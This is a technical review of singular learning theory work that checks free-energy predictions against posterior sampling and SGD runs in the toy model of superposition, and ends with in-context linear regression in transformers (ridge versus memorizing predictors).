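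The prior gave each of the 18 weights an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each sample size $n$, Chen and colleagues generated a data set and started six chains at random points. They discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 weight settings in total. They repeated this for ten data sets at each $n$ and averaged the proportions.

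To label a sample, they took the convex hull of its six arrow tips, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. They then counted the hull's corners and the sample's positive biases. A sample with five corners was a 5-gon if it had no positive bias and a 5⁺-gon if it had one. A sample with six corners was a 6-gon.

Under this rule, the polygon need not be regular, so a lopsided shape with five corners counts as a pentagon even if it is far from the solution whose loss and coefficient are used in the prediction. Chen and colleagues therefore also plotted the samples in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar points close together. They measured similarity with a distance unaffected by rotations or the order of the features, then inspected samples from each cluster. Above $n = 400$, the samples lay close to known solutions, and few fell outside the listed types.

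### The switch from pentagon to hexagon

With six features, the pentagon had the largest share of the posterior at $n = 500$, and the hexagon had the largest at $n = 700$. Their shares crossed between $n = 600$ and $n = 700$.

The pentagon leads at 500 examples even though its higher loss adds $500 \times 0.02055 \approx 10.3$ units to its free energy if the loss is the full squared error, or 5.1 if it is half the squared error. The prior offsets only 2.75 of these units, so even without an exact prediction, something else must favor the pentagon. Its lower learning coefficient is the obvious candidate.

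To predict the sample size at the switch, take each difference as hexagon minus pentagon. The loss difference $\Delta L$ is then negative, at −0.02055, and the difference in learning coefficients $\Delta\lambda$ is 1.5. The difference in constants $\Delta c$, which Chen and colleagues calculate from the prior, is 2.7535. The two free energies are equal when

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

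This equation has no closed-form solution in elementary functions, but solving it numerically gives $n = 601$, where the loss term (−12.35), the complexity term (9.60) and the constant (2.75) add up to zero. The formula favors the pentagon by about 6 to 1 at 500 examples and the hexagon by about 6 to 1 at 700. The predicted switch at 601 is at the lower edge of the observed range. Chen and colleagues conclude that the switch happens where the formula predicts.

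The prediction depends on the constant and on the scale of the loss, and both are open to question.

### What the constant contains

Chen and colleagues write that the terms in the constant $c$ are not well understood, and they assume that the main contribution comes from the prior's density at the solution. For a standard normal prior, the negative logarithm of that density is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus a term that is the same for every solution. The pentagon's five arrows and five biases give $\|w\|^2 = 7.25$. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, which give 12.76. Half the difference is 2.75, so the prior density is about 16 times higher at the pentagon.

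The formula predicts a switch at $n = 601$ with the constant and $n = 445$ without it. With the constant included and the complexity difference set to zero, it predicts a switch at $n = 134$. The learning coefficients therefore account for most of the delay, but the constant is large enough to determine whether the prediction falls inside the observed range. Near $n = 600$, each additional unit of $\Delta c$ moves the predicted switch by about 55 examples.

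A wider prior would make the constant smaller. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 reduces the difference in prior density to 0.69 and moves the predicted switch to about 485. Sampling with several priors would test this part of the calculation directly, but Chen and colleagues report only one.

The constant has other contributions besides the prior's density. A direction in which the loss rises as $\tfrac12hw^2$ adds $\tfrac12\log n + \tfrac12\log(h/2\pi)$ to the free energy. The first part belongs to the $\lambda \log n$ term and the second is a constant. The hexagon has three more such directions than the pentagon, so the factors of $2\pi$ alone lower its free energy by $\tfrac32\log 2\pi \approx 2.76$ relative to the pentagon's, which happens to cancel the prior's contribution almost exactly. The constant also depends on the curvatures $h$ and on how much room the pentagon's spare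 arrow and spare bias have to move. The calculation includes none of these three contributions.

Relabeling the features makes a smaller difference. There are 120 ways to arrange six features around a hexagon, if we count rotated arrangements as the same. For a pentagon there are 144, because any of the six features can be the spare one. Each arrangement has its own region of weights, so the 24 extra arrangements favor the pentagon by $\log(144/120) \approx 0.18$.

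Using the average loss $L$ instead of the loss on the actual data omits a larger effect. In a data set of 600 examples, each feature is active about 100 times on average, but the rarest is typically active only about 87 times. The pentagon can leave out whichever feature is rarest. The average squared error for an active feature is $1/3$ if it is left out and about 0.016 if it is at a corner, so leaving out the rarest feature instead of an average one lowers the pentagon's total squared error by about 4. The hexagon represents all six features equally well, so the imbalance does not reduce its error. Fewer of the pentagon's arrangements now contribute, which offsets part of its advantage, but the remainder would still move the predicted switch by more than a hundred examples. Averaging over ten data sets does not remove this effect, because every data set has a rarest feature.

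Some of the omitted terms favor the hexagon and others favor the pentagon. Each of the larger ones is about as large as the prior term that the calculation keeps, so the approximation can't be expected to be accurate to within a few percent.

### The missing factor of one half

Chen and colleagues state the likelihood as

$$p(x \mid w) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac12\|x - f(x,w)\|^2\right).$$

With this likelihood, the free energy formula should use half the squared error, but the calculation above uses the full squared error. Halving it reduces the loss gap from 0.02055 to 0.010275.

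| Loss in the formula | Constant $\Delta c$ | Predicted switch |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 2.75 | 601 |
| Full squared error | 0 | 445 |
| Half the squared error | 2.75 | 1,317 |
| Half the squared error | 0 | 1,010 |

Only the first row is close to the observed range of 600 to 700. The description of the sampling experiment refers to the likelihood with the factor of $1/2$. If the sampler used that likelihood, the correct prediction is 1,317, about twice the observed value. If the code instead used the full squared error, which amounts to assuming a noise variance of $1/2$, the prediction of 601 is correct and only the written formula is wrong.

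No later version of the paper settles this; Chen and colleagues still list it as a preprint from October 2023. Related code shows how much the assumed noise matters. In *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective*, Cook (2025) wrote a data generator for the toy model after a talk by Susan Wei, one of Chen's coauthors. It adds Gaussian noise to the target outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the examples. A likelihood with that much noise would multiply the squared error by 200, and the formula would favor the hexagon from the first training example. The sampled posterior behaved quite differently, so it cannot have used a noise level of 0.05.

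The stated likelihood could still be consistent with the observed switch if the omitted constants are large enough. With half the squared error, a switch between 600 and 700 requires $\Delta c$ to be between about −3.4 and −2.6. The prior contributes +2.75, so the other terms would have to favor the hexagon by about 6. The factors of $2\pi$ account for 2.76 of this. The curvatures might account for the rest, but Chen and colleagues do not calculate them.

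The speed of the changeover is another clue, because it depends much more on the loss gap than on the constant. With the full squared error, the formula gives the hexagon odds of about 1,700 to 1 over the pentagon at $n = 1{,}000$, so only about two of the 3,000 samples should be pentagons and none should be 5⁺-gons. But the t-SNE plot for one run at that sample size showed a separate, smaller cluster of pentagons and a few 5⁺-gons. If the loss is half the squared error and the constant is adjusted to put the switch at 650, about 5% of the samples at $n = 1{,}000$ should be pentagons, which fits a visible cluster better. However, a data set in which one feature is unusually rare or a chain that stays too long near its starting point could also produce extra pentagons.

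The formula predicts that the posterior favors the pentagon at smaller sample sizes and the hexagon at larger ones, and the samples show this order. The factor of one half changes only the predicted sample size of the switch. The numerical match at 601 is weaker evidence because it depends on an unresolved choice of scale and on a constant known to be incomplete.

### Why the 5⁺-gon never leads

The 5⁺-gon, a pentagon whose sixth output is a constant guess, has a loss of 0.06180, between those of the pentagon and the hexagon. The formula predicts that the posterior does not pass through the 5⁺-gon when it moves between the other two, because the 5⁺-gon has the same learning coefficient as the hexagon, 8.5.

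With equal coefficients, the logarithmic terms cancel. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.01361 and its constant is higher by 2.75, so it overtakes the 5⁺-gon at $n = 2.75/0.01361 \approx 202$. At smaller sample sizes, the 5⁺-gon is ahead of the hexagon but far behind the ordinary pentagon. At $n = 200$, the formula favors the pentagon over the 5⁺-gon by about 700 to 1. The 5⁺-gon would not overtake the pentagon until about $n = 1{,}594$, long after the hexagon has passed both. Halving the loss roughly doubles the sample size at the first crossover and more than doubles it at the second, but the 5⁺-gon still never leads.

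The samples are consistent with this. At 500 and 700 examples, Chen and colleagues found clusters of 5⁺-gons alongside the pentagons and hexagons, but at much lower probability. This is a useful check because it does not depend on exactly where the main switch occurs. A rule that ranked solutions by loss alone would put the 5⁺-gon ahead of the pentagon at every sample size.

### Four and five features

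Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with $c = 4$ and $c = 5$. With four features, the square reconstructs every input exactly and so has zero loss, which no triangle can achieve. They predicted that the square would dominate at every sample size, and it did in the posterior samples.

This is a weaker test than the one with six features. Zero loss does not guarantee a lead at small $n$, since a simpler solution with a higher loss could come first. For example, a square with one dead corner has a loss of $1/12$. If its coefficient is 1 lower than the full square's, as the highest derived values for the two suggest, it should lead up to about $n = 46$, ignoring constants. The experiment could easily miss this lead, because for $c = 4$ it sorted the samples only by the number of corners of the hull, and a dead corner still counts if its arrow has some length.

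With five features, the main competing solutions are the square, which ignores one feature, and the pentagon, which represents all five. In both the predicted and the sampled proportions, the most common solution changes from the square to the pentagon. The square with a positive spare bias has a lower loss than the ordinary square (0.05667 against 0.06667), but it is never the most common in either set of proportions. The pentagon's loss is much lower still, at 0.01583, so the pentagon becomes the most common before the intermediate solution can.

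The size of the loss gap makes it easy to predict the direction of this switch, but not its position. With the full squared error and the prior term, Chen and colleagues' four possible coefficients for the square, from 4 to 5.5, put the switch between about 186 and 383 examples. The volume argument gives a coefficient of 6.5 for $c = 5$ and puts the switch at about 74 examples. The five-feature experiment therefore supports the predicted order, but it cannot test the critical sample size as closely as the six-feature experiment can.

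### Where the sampling stops being reliable

Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the six-feature results below $n = 400$. With so few examples, the posterior is spread out and many samples are far from any known solution, so small fluctuations can move a sample across the boundary between two types. Squares with dead corners also begin to hold a noticeable share of the posterior, and there may be other high-loss solutions that nobody has listed.

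The predictions are uncertain in this range too, because they depend on the square's estimated coefficient. With the estimate of 5.30 for the ordinary square, the formula predicts a switch to the pentagon at about 262 examples. With the value of 7.5 from the volume argument, the switch would come at about ten. For the square with one positive spare bias, Chen and colleagues give an example in which the coefficient rises by 2 between the square and the pentagon, which puts the switch at about 380. Their own sampling estimate for that square implies a rise of only 1.24, which moves the switch to about 237. If the predicted and sampled proportions of squares agree below 400, that agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

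At large $n$ the chains fail because the posterior concentrates tightly around each solution, with very little probability in between, and a chain rarely crosses the gap. Chen and colleagues checked for this failure by plotting the loss and polygon type of each sample in order, to see whether every chain visited the types that the others had reached. At $n = 300$ and $n = 1{,}000$ the chains moved between types. At $n = 4{,}000$ most chains started in the 5⁺-gon region and rarely left it, and only one of these reached the hexagon. The measured share of hexagons therefore depended mainly on how many chains had started in the hexagon region.

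According to the formula, the hexagon should hold almost all of the posterior at $n = 4{,}000$, whichever scale is used for the loss. The chains did not show this because moving between solutions is difficult, which may also explain why SGD runs did not reach the hexagon.

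## 2023 onward: which polygon gradient descent favored

With 1,000 examples, the posterior strongly favors the hexagon, but when Chen and colleagues trained the six-feature network with SGD on that many examples, they saw no run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The runs moved through various squares, and some reached the pentagon. Some went from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, which ranks below both the pentagon and the hexagon in the posterior.

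### Two sets of training runs

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues started each run at a square and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights. They trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), or 225,000 steps in total, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They chose these starting points to make runs meet high-loss solutions early, when transitions are easier to observe. Most runs still had no transition. Out of 30 random seeds, they plotted the seven runs that had one, in addition to the example that opens the paper.

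In the other experiment, they started 400 runs from weights drawn from the posterior at $n = 100$ and trained each for 5,000 epochs on a data set of the same size as before. With so few examples, the posterior is spread out, so these starting points varied much more.

In both experiments the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the levels matched the losses of the known solutions. Training is expected to slow somewhat near these solutions, because the gradient is zero at a critical point, but the runs could have paused at unlisted solutions instead. The solutions that hold most of the posterior are therefore also among those where training pauses.

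Chen and colleagues list these sequences of training transitions, in which each plus sign marks a spare feature with a positive bias and each minus sign marks a dead corner:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

The step from 4⁺ to 5 is the most common in the eight individually plotted runs. Four include it and end at the pentagon, while the other four end at squares. None of the eight reaches the 5⁺-gon, so the step from 5 to 5⁺ presumably comes from the set of 400.

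### One working corner at a time

In every step of these sequences except 5 to 5⁺, the network loses one positive spare bias and gains one working corner, a regularity that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. Between squares, this always lowers the loss by $7/144 \approx 0.049$, because the new corner removes $1/18$ and losing the constant guess adds back $1/144$. Each plotted run began with one or two positive spare biases, made the same number of transitions, and stopped when none was left.

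The ReLU may explain this. If a feature's output is zero for every input, a small change in its bias leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for that bias is zero. A positive bias keeps the output above zero, so training can still adjust the feature and turn it into a corner.

In the pentagon, small changes to the sixth feature's arrow and bias leave every output unchanged, so the gradient for both is zero on every example and SGD doesn't move them. To form a hexagon, the sixth arrow would have to grow from near zero to a length of 1.32, while the other five moved from 72° apart to 60°.

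Chen and colleagues write that the transition from pentagon to hexagon may occur, but with low probability at each SGD step. But the network's formula suggests that if the sixth bias is clearly negative and the arrow is short, SGD cannot begin this transition at all unless something else, such as added noise, moves the weights. The transition from 5 to 5⁺ is possible only if the sixth output still responds to some inputs when training gets near the pentagon.

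### Falling loss and rising estimates

Chen and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient every 30 epochs during training. At each transition the loss dropped and the estimate jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". They read it as a sign that SGD, like the posterior, begins with simple, inaccurate solutions and moves toward complex, accurate ones.

The sampler settings weaken this evidence. Chen and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 throughout, because they could not know in advance which solutions a run would visit. This is 20 to 2,000 times larger than the step sizes they had chosen by hand for individual solutions. At high-loss squares, the sampler often moved to a solution with lower loss, and the estimated learning coefficient was negative. Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the estimates is still correct.

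But this kind of failure would tend to produce a rising staircase even if the true coefficient stayed the same. Early in training, the sampler can find many nearby points with lower loss, which pull the estimate down, and later it can find fewer. The estimates made with hand-chosen step sizes are better evidence. They also rise at every listed transition, though their step sizes grow along with them.

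### Training against the posterior's ranking

At $n = 1{,}000$, both the free energy formula and the posterior samples rank the hexagon first, the pentagon second and the 5⁺-gon third. None of the eight plotted gradient descent runs ended at the hexagon, although each used 1,000 training examples. Two ended at the ordinary square, which is more than 100 times less probable than the hexagon under the formula, even if the loss is half the squared error. If the loss is the full squared error, the odds against the square are far larger.

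The step from 5 to 5⁺ goes against the posterior's ranking. At 1,000 examples, the formula favors the pentagon over the 5⁺-gon by about 31 to 1 with the full squared error and by about 1,000 to 1 with half. SGD still moved to the 5⁺-gon, which is unsurprising because it follows the gradient of the loss, and that gradient does not penalize a solution for occupying a smaller volume.

The 5⁺-gon overtakes the pentagon in posterior probability at about $n = 1{,}594$ with the full squared error. By then the hexagon is more than a hundred million times as probable as either, so neither holds a noticeable share of the posterior.

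### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that the transitions seen in training have Bayesian antecedents. If a run moves from solution A to solution B, the posterior should also switch from favoring A to favoring B at some sample size. A switch in the posterior need not appear in training, so the missing step from pentagon to hexagon does not refute the hypothesis. A training transition with no corresponding switch in the posterior would refute it.

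They count a Bayesian transition at any sample size where two solutions swap places in the posterior's ranking, even if a third solution has nearly all the probability. The switch from 5 to 5⁺ counts only because the definition is this broad.

To look for antecedents, they plotted the free energies of each pair of solutions against $n$ and checked whether the curves cross, using the same coefficients and constants as in their posterior predictions. The table gives the crossing points calculated from those values using the full squared error.

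| Training transition | Drop in loss | Rise in $\lambda$ | Crossing at $n$ | Chen and colleagues' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.049 | 0.07 | 14 | Inconclusive |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.049 | 0.20 | 23 | Inconclusive |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.049 | 0.80 | 82 | Antecedent suggested |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.049 | 0.90 | 94 | Antecedent suggested |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 0.049 | 1.66 | 190 | Antecedent suggested |
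| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 0.049 | 1.90 | 222 | Antecedent suggested |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 0.035 | 1.24 | 237 | Antecedent suggested |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 0.007 | 1.50 | 1,594 | Antecedent suggested |

In the two inconclusive cases, the coefficients differ by only 0.07 and 0.20, while the individual estimates vary across chains by 0.76 to 1.00. The crossings also occur at only 14 and 23 examples, where the constant matters as much as the complexity term. The formula describes large samples, so it probably does not apply at these sizes.

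The other square transitions and the step to the pentagon cross between 82 and 237 examples. Chen and colleagues caution against relying on their posterior samples below 400 examples, so they could not confirm most of the antecedents by sampling. Only the antecedent from 5 to 5⁺ is above 400.

### How strong the test is

Training lowers the loss anyway, so the hypothesis's main additional prediction is that $\lambda$ should rise at each transition. In 151 of the 153 pairs among the 18 known solutions, the solution with the lower loss also has the higher estimated coefficient. Even a process that jumped at random to any known solution with a lower loss would therefore almost always show a rising estimate.

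The opposing staircases therefore mostly reflect the toy model's solutions, in which accuracy and estimated complexity rise together. They are weak evidence about whether complexity affects which solutions SGD reaches. A stronger test would use a network where many of the available lower-loss solutions are simpler than the current one, and check whether runs avoid them.

If training visits solutions in the order that the posterior does as data accumulate, the crossing points should increase along each sequence, which is a somewhat stronger prediction of the hypothesis. They do increase, from 23 to 94, from 82 to 222, and from 190 to 237 to 1,594. The prediction could have failed, but the difference between 190 and 237 is too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients of the squares.

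That uncertainty also affects the most common transition in the plotted runs, from 4⁺ to 5. The estimated coefficient for the 4⁺-gon is 5.76, which makes the pentagon more complex. But the volume argument that gives 7.5 for the ordinary square gives 8 for the 4⁺-gon, because the positive spare bias is no longer free. The pentagon, at 7, would then be both more accurate and simpler, and the formula would put the crossing at about four examples, too few for the formula to be meaningful. Even if 8 is not the right value for a few hundred examples, the antecedent for this transition depends on an estimated difference in complexity that could have the wrong sign.

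The choice of starting points also makes the results more likely to support the hypothesis. Runs that start near high-loss squares almost inevitably visit high-loss solutions first. Runs that start from the posterior at $n = 100$ begin among the solutions that the posterior favors at small sample sizes, so part of the agreement in order comes from the starting points. Neither experiment started from the small random weights that practitioners usually use.

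*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a network to guide a mouse to cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and at a random place in the others. In the run they show in detail, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region in a fixed way, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally went straight to the cheese. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best strategy, fell at each transition while the estimated learning coefficient rose.

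This shows that the pattern is not limited to polygons, but it tests the same weak prediction. Elliott and colleagues also report that the estimate fell gradually during the last stage of every run, although the mouse's behavior and the regret hardly changed. The staircase picture leaves out this decline. Larsson's analysis of noisy gradient descent may explain it, since it predicts a drift toward lower $\lambda$ among settings with equal loss.

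### Noise, starting point and time

Chen and colleagues give two reasons why a Bayesian transition might never appear in training, distance and barriers of high loss, and both are relevant to the hexagon. From the 5⁺-gon, for instance, the loss rises in every direction except rotation, so a training run would have to increase its loss before it could move anywhere else.

The pentagon adds a different obstacle, the form of SGD's noise. The samplers used to study the posterior can move a weight even when its gradient is zero. If they push the pentagon's spare bias above zero, the sixth output switches on and the loss starts to fall toward that of the 5⁺-gon. SGD's noise comes only from differences between batches, so a weight whose gradient is zero on every example gets no noise and cannot drift. Theories that assume equally strong noise in all directions, like Larsson's, do not describe this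 case.

Unlike the posterior, a training run also depends on its starting point. In the plotted SGD runs, the number of transitions after the first solution matched the number of positive spare biases at that solution. A run that began at 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ made one transition and stopped at 4⁻⁻, which has only two working corners, although the data set could support a hexagon.

Comparing training time with sample size requires a rule for converting training steps into data points. Elliott and colleagues count the examples seen so far, which is the batch size times the number of steps. They use this count only for qualitative predictions, in a setting where every batch contains new episodes.

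This count gives the wrong timescale for the polygon runs. With batches of 20, a run reaches its 601st example just after step 30, so by this count the hexagon should take over almost immediately. The sequence up to the 5⁺-gon should be complete after 80 steps, less than two epochs. But the observed plateaus were long enough to appear in estimates taken once every 1,500 steps. Repeated passes through the data add no independent examples, but counting only distinct examples does not correct the timescale, because that number stops growing after the first epoch.

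### When theory predicts agreement

The porous-material model of Hennick and De Baerdemacker is the most direct theory of when SGD and the posterior agree. In their experiments, the distance the weights travel grows more slowly late in training than in ordinary random motion. A low learning coefficient means a large volume of good weights, which can trap a run and slow it down.

For a region in which the noise strength $D$ is roughly constant, they derive the long-run distribution of the weights:

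$$p_s(w) \propto \exp\bigl(-\gamma L(w)/D\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the downhill pull. This has the same form as the likelihood part of the posterior, with $\gamma/D$ in place of the number of data points. More noise spreads the weights out, as fewer data would.

The idea was tested by training many identical small networks on a standard problem, separating two crescents of points. The solutions were grouped into clusters, and SGD ended up in one cluster more often than a posterior sampler did. After a correction for accessibility, the two distributions over clusters nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.009. However, the correction has a free length scale, which was chosen by comparing the predicted SGD distribution with the observed one, so the close match is partly a result of fitting.

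The theory does not apply to most of what happened in the polygon runs. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume large batches and an approximate steady state, and they treat $D$ as a single number within a region. In their model, this requires $\lambda$ to be roughly constant in that region, which they say tends to hold away from transitions. The theory can explain how SGD distributes its weights around one solution, but not how quickly a run leaves for another. In the pentagon, the assumption about $D$ also fails, because the noise is zero along the three spare directions but not along the others.

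### Predicting how long a transition takes

If transitions in training are related to free energy, the size of the change in free energy might predict how long a transition takes. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this idea with a formula modeled on the Arrhenius law of chemistry:

$$r \propto \exp(\beta_{\text{eff}}\,\Delta F).$$

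Here $r$ is the number of training steps between two states of a run, $\Delta F$ is the difference in free energy between them, and $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is a constant that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size. If the formula is right, plotting $\log r$ against $\Delta F$ should give a straight line.

Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 iterations and estimated $\lambda$ at 100 checkpoints in each run. He smoothed the loss curve and counted a segment as a transition if it contained at least 10% of the run's total drop in loss. The fitted line sloped upward with this method, but downward with a simpler one that didn't use smoothing. The transition times fell into three narrow clusters, which he suspects were partly a product of the detection method. He judged the experiment inconclusive.

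He also trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, a standard task for studying grokking. Of these, 168 first memorized the training examples and later generalized. The line fitted to these runs sloped downward, which he counts as support for the hypothesis, but it explained little of the variation between runs.

Even a downward slope is difficult to interpret. Lakkapragada's formula, as written, implies an upward slope when $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is positive. His verbal explanation, that a larger drop in free energy takes exponentially longer, could imply a downward slope if $\Delta F$ were the final free energy minus the initial one, but the paper defines it as the initial minus the final. Because either sign could count as support, the test provides little evidence about the hypothesis.

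The comparison with chemistry also suggests measuring barrier heights, because in the Arrhenius law the reaction rate depends on the height of the barrier that molecules must cross, not on the difference in energy between start and finish. Diamond would lower its free energy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature the barrier is so high that it effectively never does. Lakkapragada lists estimating free energy barriers between regions of weight space as an open problem. Without a method for this, the toy model can't be used to test directly whether barriers determine when transitions happen.

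### The "Opposing staircases" problem

Levine's September 2026 problem, "Opposing staircases," is to connect the posterior with gradient descent. He proposes solving it first for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row without any ReLU. Their training can be solved exactly under certain starting conditions.

Such a network has to learn several independent patterns, or modes, that link inputs to outputs. Let $s$ be the strength of a mode in the data and $a$ the strength the network has learned so far. With two matrices and balanced starting weights, gradient descent in continuous time gives

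$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the timescale. While $a$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to itself, so almost nothing seems to happen for a long time. It then rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Stronger modes grow faster and finish earlier. If their rises are far enough apart in time, the loss falls in a staircase, with one drop per mode.

The derivation of this staircase uses only the equations of gradient descent, not a posterior. The strengths of the modes and the starting weights determine the order and timing of the steps. Levine asks whether a suitable version of the learning coefficient nevertheless rises at each step.

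The usual definition of the learning coefficient fails at saddles, which is where the plateaus lie. Levine suggests one possible replacement, which is to measure the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below, and take the exponent with which this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The task is to find the right definition, calculate the coefficient at each saddle, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss falls.

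The suggested exponent has a problem even in the smallest case, a network with one input, one output and two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$. The saddle is at $a = b = 0$, and near it the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about $s\,ab$. The weights with $|s\,ab| < \epsilon$ form a thin cross around the two axes, with an area of order $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the exponent is 1. At the end of training, the weights lie on the curve $ab = s$. The loss rises quadratically away from this curve, so the exponent there is $1/2$. It therefore falls from 1 to $1/2$ when the network learns its only mode, but in the staircase picture it should rise.

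Even in larger networks, the exponent at a saddle cannot count the learned modes in the way that $\lambda$ counts the directions that are not flat at a minimum. Near any saddle, a surface with one dimension fewer than the weight space separates weights with higher loss than the saddle from weights with lower loss. The volume of weights around this surface whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the saddle's shrinks no faster than $\epsilon$, so the exponent is at most 1, however many modes the network has learned.

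Levine recommends running the usual sampling estimator along a simulated staircase as a first check, because it returns a number at any weight setting. The polygon runs give reason for caution, since that number could be negative at a saddle for the same reason it was negative at the high-loss squares.

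## 2023 to 2024: two ways for a transformer to do regression from its prompt

The polygon network has 18 weights, and researchers can draw its solutions as shapes. A transformer trained to do regression has tens of thousands to millions of weights, and nobody can list all its solutions. But statisticians have exact formulas for two competing ways of predicting in this task, so researchers can check which one a trained network matches. One works for any regression problem, and the other relies on having memorized the problems in the training data. In 2023 two groups found that some networks first match the general method and later move toward the memorizing one.

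### The regression task

Each prompt is a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ followed by a new input $x_k$, and the network has to predict $y_k$. Every $x$ is a vector of $D$ random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A hidden vector $t$, also of length $D$, determines the answers:

$$y = t \cdot x + \text{noise}.$$

The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The vector $t$ is the task, which stays the same within a prompt but can change between prompts. The network is not given $t$, so it has to infer it from the pairs. It does this without changing its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. The loss is the squared error averaged over all positions in the prompt, including the first, where the network must predict without any examples.

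If the number of training tasks is unlimited, every prompt gets a new $t$ from a standard normal distribution. If it is limited, the researchers draw $M$ tasks once, where $M$ is the task diversity, and each prompt uses one of them at random. The inputs and noise are new in every prompt, so the only thing to memorize is the list of tasks.

### Two predictors and why each is optimal

The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of $y_k$ given everything in the prompt. Since the noise has mean zero, that mean is $\hat t \cdot x_k$, where $\hat t$ is the average of all possible tasks, weighted by their probability given the examples. By Bayes' rule, a task's probability is proportional to how often it occurs in training times the likelihood of the examples under that task.

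With $M$ equally common tasks $t_1, \dots, t_M$, only the fit matters:

$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, t_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_i\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr),$$

with the $p_i$ scaled to add up to one. This is the memorizing predictor. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, call it dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error.

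With unlimited tasks, the fit has to be multiplied by the normal density of $t$, which is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12\|t\|^2)$. The logarithm of the product is quadratic in $t$, so the result is another Gaussian, and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge predictor:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt, $y$ lists their answers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and here the best penalty strength equals the noise variance.

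dMMSE has the lowest possible expected loss on prompts from the $M$ training tasks, and ridge has the lowest on new tasks drawn from the normal distribution. Carroll and colleagues note that for any fixed prompt the dMMSE estimate approaches the ridge estimate as $M$ grows, because a large sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from. The gap between their losses on the training tasks therefore shrinks as $M$ grows, but stays above zero for any finite $M$. Most of the gap comes from early positions in the prompt, because both estimates converge to the true task as the number of examples increases.

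Both predictors use Bayes' rule to infer the task from a single prompt, not to compare settings of the network's weights. A network trained on only $M$ tasks that matches ridge is not Bayes-optimal for its training prompts, which is what "non-Bayesian" means in the title of Raventós and colleagues' paper. Bayesian inference over the weights could still favor such a network at a given sample size.

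### An example with two training tasks

When $D = 1$, a task is the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and the two training tasks are the slopes 0.5 and 1.5. The table gives both predictions for a new input $x = 1$, where the prediction equals the estimated slope.

| Examples $(x, y)$ in the prompt | Ridge | Memorizing (dMMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.96 | 1.19 |
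| (1, 1.2), (2, 2.8) | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| (1, −1), (2, −2) | −0.95 | 0.50 |

Without examples, ridge predicts zero and the memorizing predictor uses the average of its two task slopes. After the example (1, 1.2), ridge estimates the slope by dividing $xy = 1.2$ by $x^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.25$, which gives 0.96. The memorizing predictor weights its two slopes by how well they fit the example. The slope 1.5 has an error of 0.3 and the other slope has an error of 0.7. The example is therefore $\exp(0.8) \approx 2.2$ times as likely under the slope 1.5, which gets 69% of the weight. A second example from the same task moves almost all of the weight to 1.5, while ridge's estimate is still 1.30.

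In the last row the true slope is −1, which is not a training task. Ridge comes close to it after two examples. The memorizing predictor picks the nearer of the two training slopes and would not improve with more examples.

### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues studied which predictor a transformer learns as $M$ increases, up to $2^{20}$ (about a million). They used eight-dimensional tasks, prompts of up to 16 pairs and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, for a total of 128 million prompts. To see which predictor a network matched, they measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and each predictor's.

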